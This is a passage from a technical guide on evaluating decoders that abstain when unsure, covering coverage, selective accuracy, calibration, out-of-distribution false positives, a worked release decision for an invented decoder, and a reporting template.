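| Recalibrate and move the threshold with the scores | 70% | 90% | Lower if it works | 90% | Same |
| Answer only when two decoders agree | 63% | 95.6% | At least 0.042 | 100% | Same or lower |

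Raising the threshold improves most of the results in this table but lowers coverage, and averages can hide harm to a subgroup. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five datasets with misleading clues. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube may miss the fluid in patients who have not yet been treated.

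On a dataset of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more, because it was especially confident about its mistakes in that group. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to have similar accuracy across groups.

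Recalibration changes which answers the decoder releases if the threshold stays the same. Terven and colleagues kept their thresholds at 0.65 and 0.85 and averaged the results. On TriviaQA, recalibration cut coverage from 71.0% to 20.2% and the error rate among released answers from 35.7% to 23.0%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779. Training a separate model to recognise right answers raised the AUROC to 0.852. Compared with recalibration, it increased coverage to 30.9% and reduced the error rate to 14.5%.

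Fitting a recalibration to all inputs together can also worsen calibration for one group. In *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation*, the recalibration pulled confidence on the easier queries towards the overall accuracy, which increased ECE on those queries.

Answering only when two decoders agree also affects calibration. The invented decoder's remaining answers would have an average confidence of about 91% but be right 95.6% of the time. Because of this gap, ECE would be at least 0.042 and its upper 95% limit would be above 0.05, so the developers would have to recalibrate after adding the rule. The two decoders would always agree on released answers, so the agreement criterion would be uninformative without a third decoder.

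The same trade-off appears in *Theoria* (2026), which checks answers to difficult exam questions. Its own checker approved 56.8% of the answers, and 91.4% of those were right. When a second checker also had to approve, coverage fell to 41.6% and accuracy rose to 96.1%. When approval from any one of three checkers was enough, coverage was 75.7% and accuracy was 89.3%.

How much a rule like this helps depends on the errors the decoders share. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared always giving the most common answer among four language models with answering only when all four agreed.

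| Questions | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage when all four agree | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions, so even requiring all four to agree would not catch those errors. Liu also tried querying two models first and using all four only if the two disagreed. This matched the accuracy of always querying four, with an average of 2.2 model calls per question on MATH-500, so a system can respond to disagreement by querying more models instead of abstaining.

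Different criteria can also favor different decoders. Li, Sha and colleagues trained the same image network in two ways. The standard version was better at ranking its own errors on ordinary images, while the other was better at detecting handwritten digits, which were out-of-distribution. If developers set fixed bounds, they have to choose between two such decoders only when both meet every bound, and they then need a tiebreaker that they chose in advance.

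### The worked decision

The decoder and the bounds below are invented. A real plan would derive the bounds from the intended use, as described earlier. The developers have set the threshold at 0.85 using tuning data, and the plan requires the decoder to meet every criterion. It uses the measured share to assess coverage and a one-sided 95% limit for everything else.

The 1,000 ordinary inputs give the same results as before. The testers also run 500 signals recorded during another task and 200 noise inputs, all of which should get no answer.

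| Criterion | Bound | Result | 95% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 70% | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | Not used | Pass |
| Selective accuracy | At least 85% | 630 of 700 (90%) | At least 87.9% | Pass |
| ECE on answered inputs | At most 0.05 | 0.019 | At most about 0.037 | Pass |
| Agreement with second decoder | At least 85% | 630 of 700 (90%) | At least 87.9% | Pass |
| OOD false positives, other task | At most 5% | 10 of 500 (2%) | At most about 3.4% | Pass |
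| OOD false positives, noise | At most 5% | 12 of 200 (6%) | Just under 10% | Fail |

The decoder fails, so the developers do not release it for the planned use. Its good results on other criteria can't compensate, because accuracy on real speech doesn't help a user when the decoder produces a sentence from noise.

A decoder with a true false-positive rate of exactly 5% on noise would answer 12 or more of 200 noise inputs about three times in ten, so the failure doesn't prove that this decoder's rate is above 5%. But the developers have to show that the rate is low enough, and with 200 inputs that would have required four false positives or fewer.

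Pooling the two OOD sets would have reversed the decision. Together they produced 22 false positives in 700 inputs, or 3.1%, with an upper limit of about 4.5%. The plan prevents this by giving each set its own bound.

The lower limit on coverage is 67.5%, so the decoder would also have failed a plan that required it to demonstrate 70% coverage. Developers who want to demonstrate 70% have to aim for higher coverage when they set the threshold.

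### What may follow a failure

The developers can go back to development data and try to reduce false positives on noise. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might meet that criterion, but coverage would fall to 40%. A separate check for noise, with its own threshold, is more promising.

Such a check should supplement the confidence score. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that detectors designed for out-of-distribution inputs were worse than ordinary confidence at catching an image classifier's mistakes. They built a score that complements confidence better, using the distance between an image and the training images of its predicted class after removing the directions that mainly separate the classes. Combined with confidence, this score ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. Each of those images still had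 a correct label, so the developers would have to measure the effect on noise themselves.

If the noise check rejected even one of the 700 ordinary inputs that the decoder now answers, coverage would drop below 70%, which is too low. The next threshold down is 0.65, where selective accuracy is only 82%. The developers may therefore also need a finer confidence score.

After any of these changes, the whole test has to be repeated on fresh data, including the parts the decoder passed. The old noise inputs can be used for development. A larger noise set would also help. A new decoder with a true false-positive rate of 2% has a 63% chance of passing with 200 noise inputs and a 97% chance with 500.

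The developers could also release the decoder for a narrower use in which little noise reaches it. Suppose a sensor check blocks bad recordings, so that at most 1% of the decoder's inputs are noise. With a false-positive rate of 10%, users would see at most one invented answer per thousand inputs. The developers would need to test the sensor check separately. They should also test the decoder on noise that gets past the check, because it may look more like speech than the original 200 inputs did.

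A pass obtained by relaxing the limit after a failure is much weaker evidence. In the second round of their reader study, Lu and colleagues set the limit on wrong rankings at 10%, and the reader failed because one of its eight rankings in one half of the test was wrong. They then raised the limit to 20%, which also changed the confidence threshold, and the reader passed with one error in ten. They disclose that they made this change after seeing an earlier failure. Their 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, so the result would not show that the rate is below 20% by the standard used in the worked decision.

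### A reporting template

*TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, reports that papers on diagnostic systems often leave out how the threshold was chosen, how missing data were handled, and the results for subgroups. STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic studies described in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, also covers where the data came from, who labelled them, and whether the system was tested outside its original setting.

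The template below adapts these requirements to an abstaining decoder. The subgroup figures extend the earlier example of a user who gets tired late in the day.

| Item | What to report | Entry for the invented decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Version, signal processing, language model, intended use | Version 1, for everyday messages |
| Test data | Source, dates, number of people and sessions, exclusions | 1,000 inputs, none excluded |
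| Answer key | Who made it, and what counts as a match | Sentences shown on a screen; every word must match |
| Threshold | Its value and the data used to set it | 0.85, from tuning data |
| Abstentions | Number, reasons, and how many withheld answers were right | 300 for low confidence; 140 of the withheld answers were right |
| Main measures | Counts, limits and bounds | As in the decision table |
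| Second decoder | How it differs, and how many errors both make | Different architecture; same wrong answer on 28 inputs |
| OOD inputs | Each kind separately | Other task: 10 of 500; noise: 12 of 200 |
| Subgroups | Coverage and selective accuracy for each | Late in the day: 100 of 200 answered, 60 right; otherwise: 600 of 800 answered, 570 right |
| Changes to the plan | What changed, when and why | None |
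| Decision | Verdict, reason and permitted use | Not released; failed on noise |

The subgroup row shows that late in the day, the decoder answers only half the inputs and gets 40% of those answers wrong. None of the criteria covered this problem. The developers should add a bound for this group to the next plan, or exclude late-day use from any narrower release.

The entry on the answer key matters because strict matching can count correct answers as errors. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that automatic matching had marked 40 of them wrong even though their meaning was correct. The responses were not chosen at random, so this proportion does not estimate the overall rate of marking errors. Correcting the 40 marks left the main comparison on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

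### What to recheck after release

Any change to the decoder, its language model, its signal processing or its threshold requires a new test. Developers can't rely on the confidence scores to reveal whether retraining has made the decoder worse. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained activation oracles that became worse at naming certain words, the oracles' uncertainty about those words rose in some set-ups and fell in others.

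The signal can also change while the decoder stays the same. Developers don't need labels to track coverage, the distribution of confidence scores and agreement with the second decoder. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but steady values don't prove that accuracy hasn't dropped.

Accuracy can also stay steady while the signal gets worse, as in the earlier example of noisier inputs. *Improved error correction with leakage reduction units built into qubit measurement* (2025) describes a quantum processor whose qubits sometimes leave the two states used for computation. When the experimenters discarded runs on which a neural decoder had low confidence, the logical error rate stayed nearly flat even as this fault became more common. Discarding runs also used exponentially more data as experiments grew longer, so operators need to track coverage at the experiment length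 they use.

Checking accuracy and calibration requires new labels, and small samples often miss a decline. Suppose the invented decoder's selective accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. With 100 labelled answers, reviewers could show that it had dropped below 85% only about a third of the time, but with 500 they could do so about 90% of the time. They should also label some of the withheld inputs to check whether the decoder has started to withhold more right answers.

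The OOD sets need updating as users encounter kinds of input the developers did not foresee. Each new kind can become a named set with its own bound in the next test.
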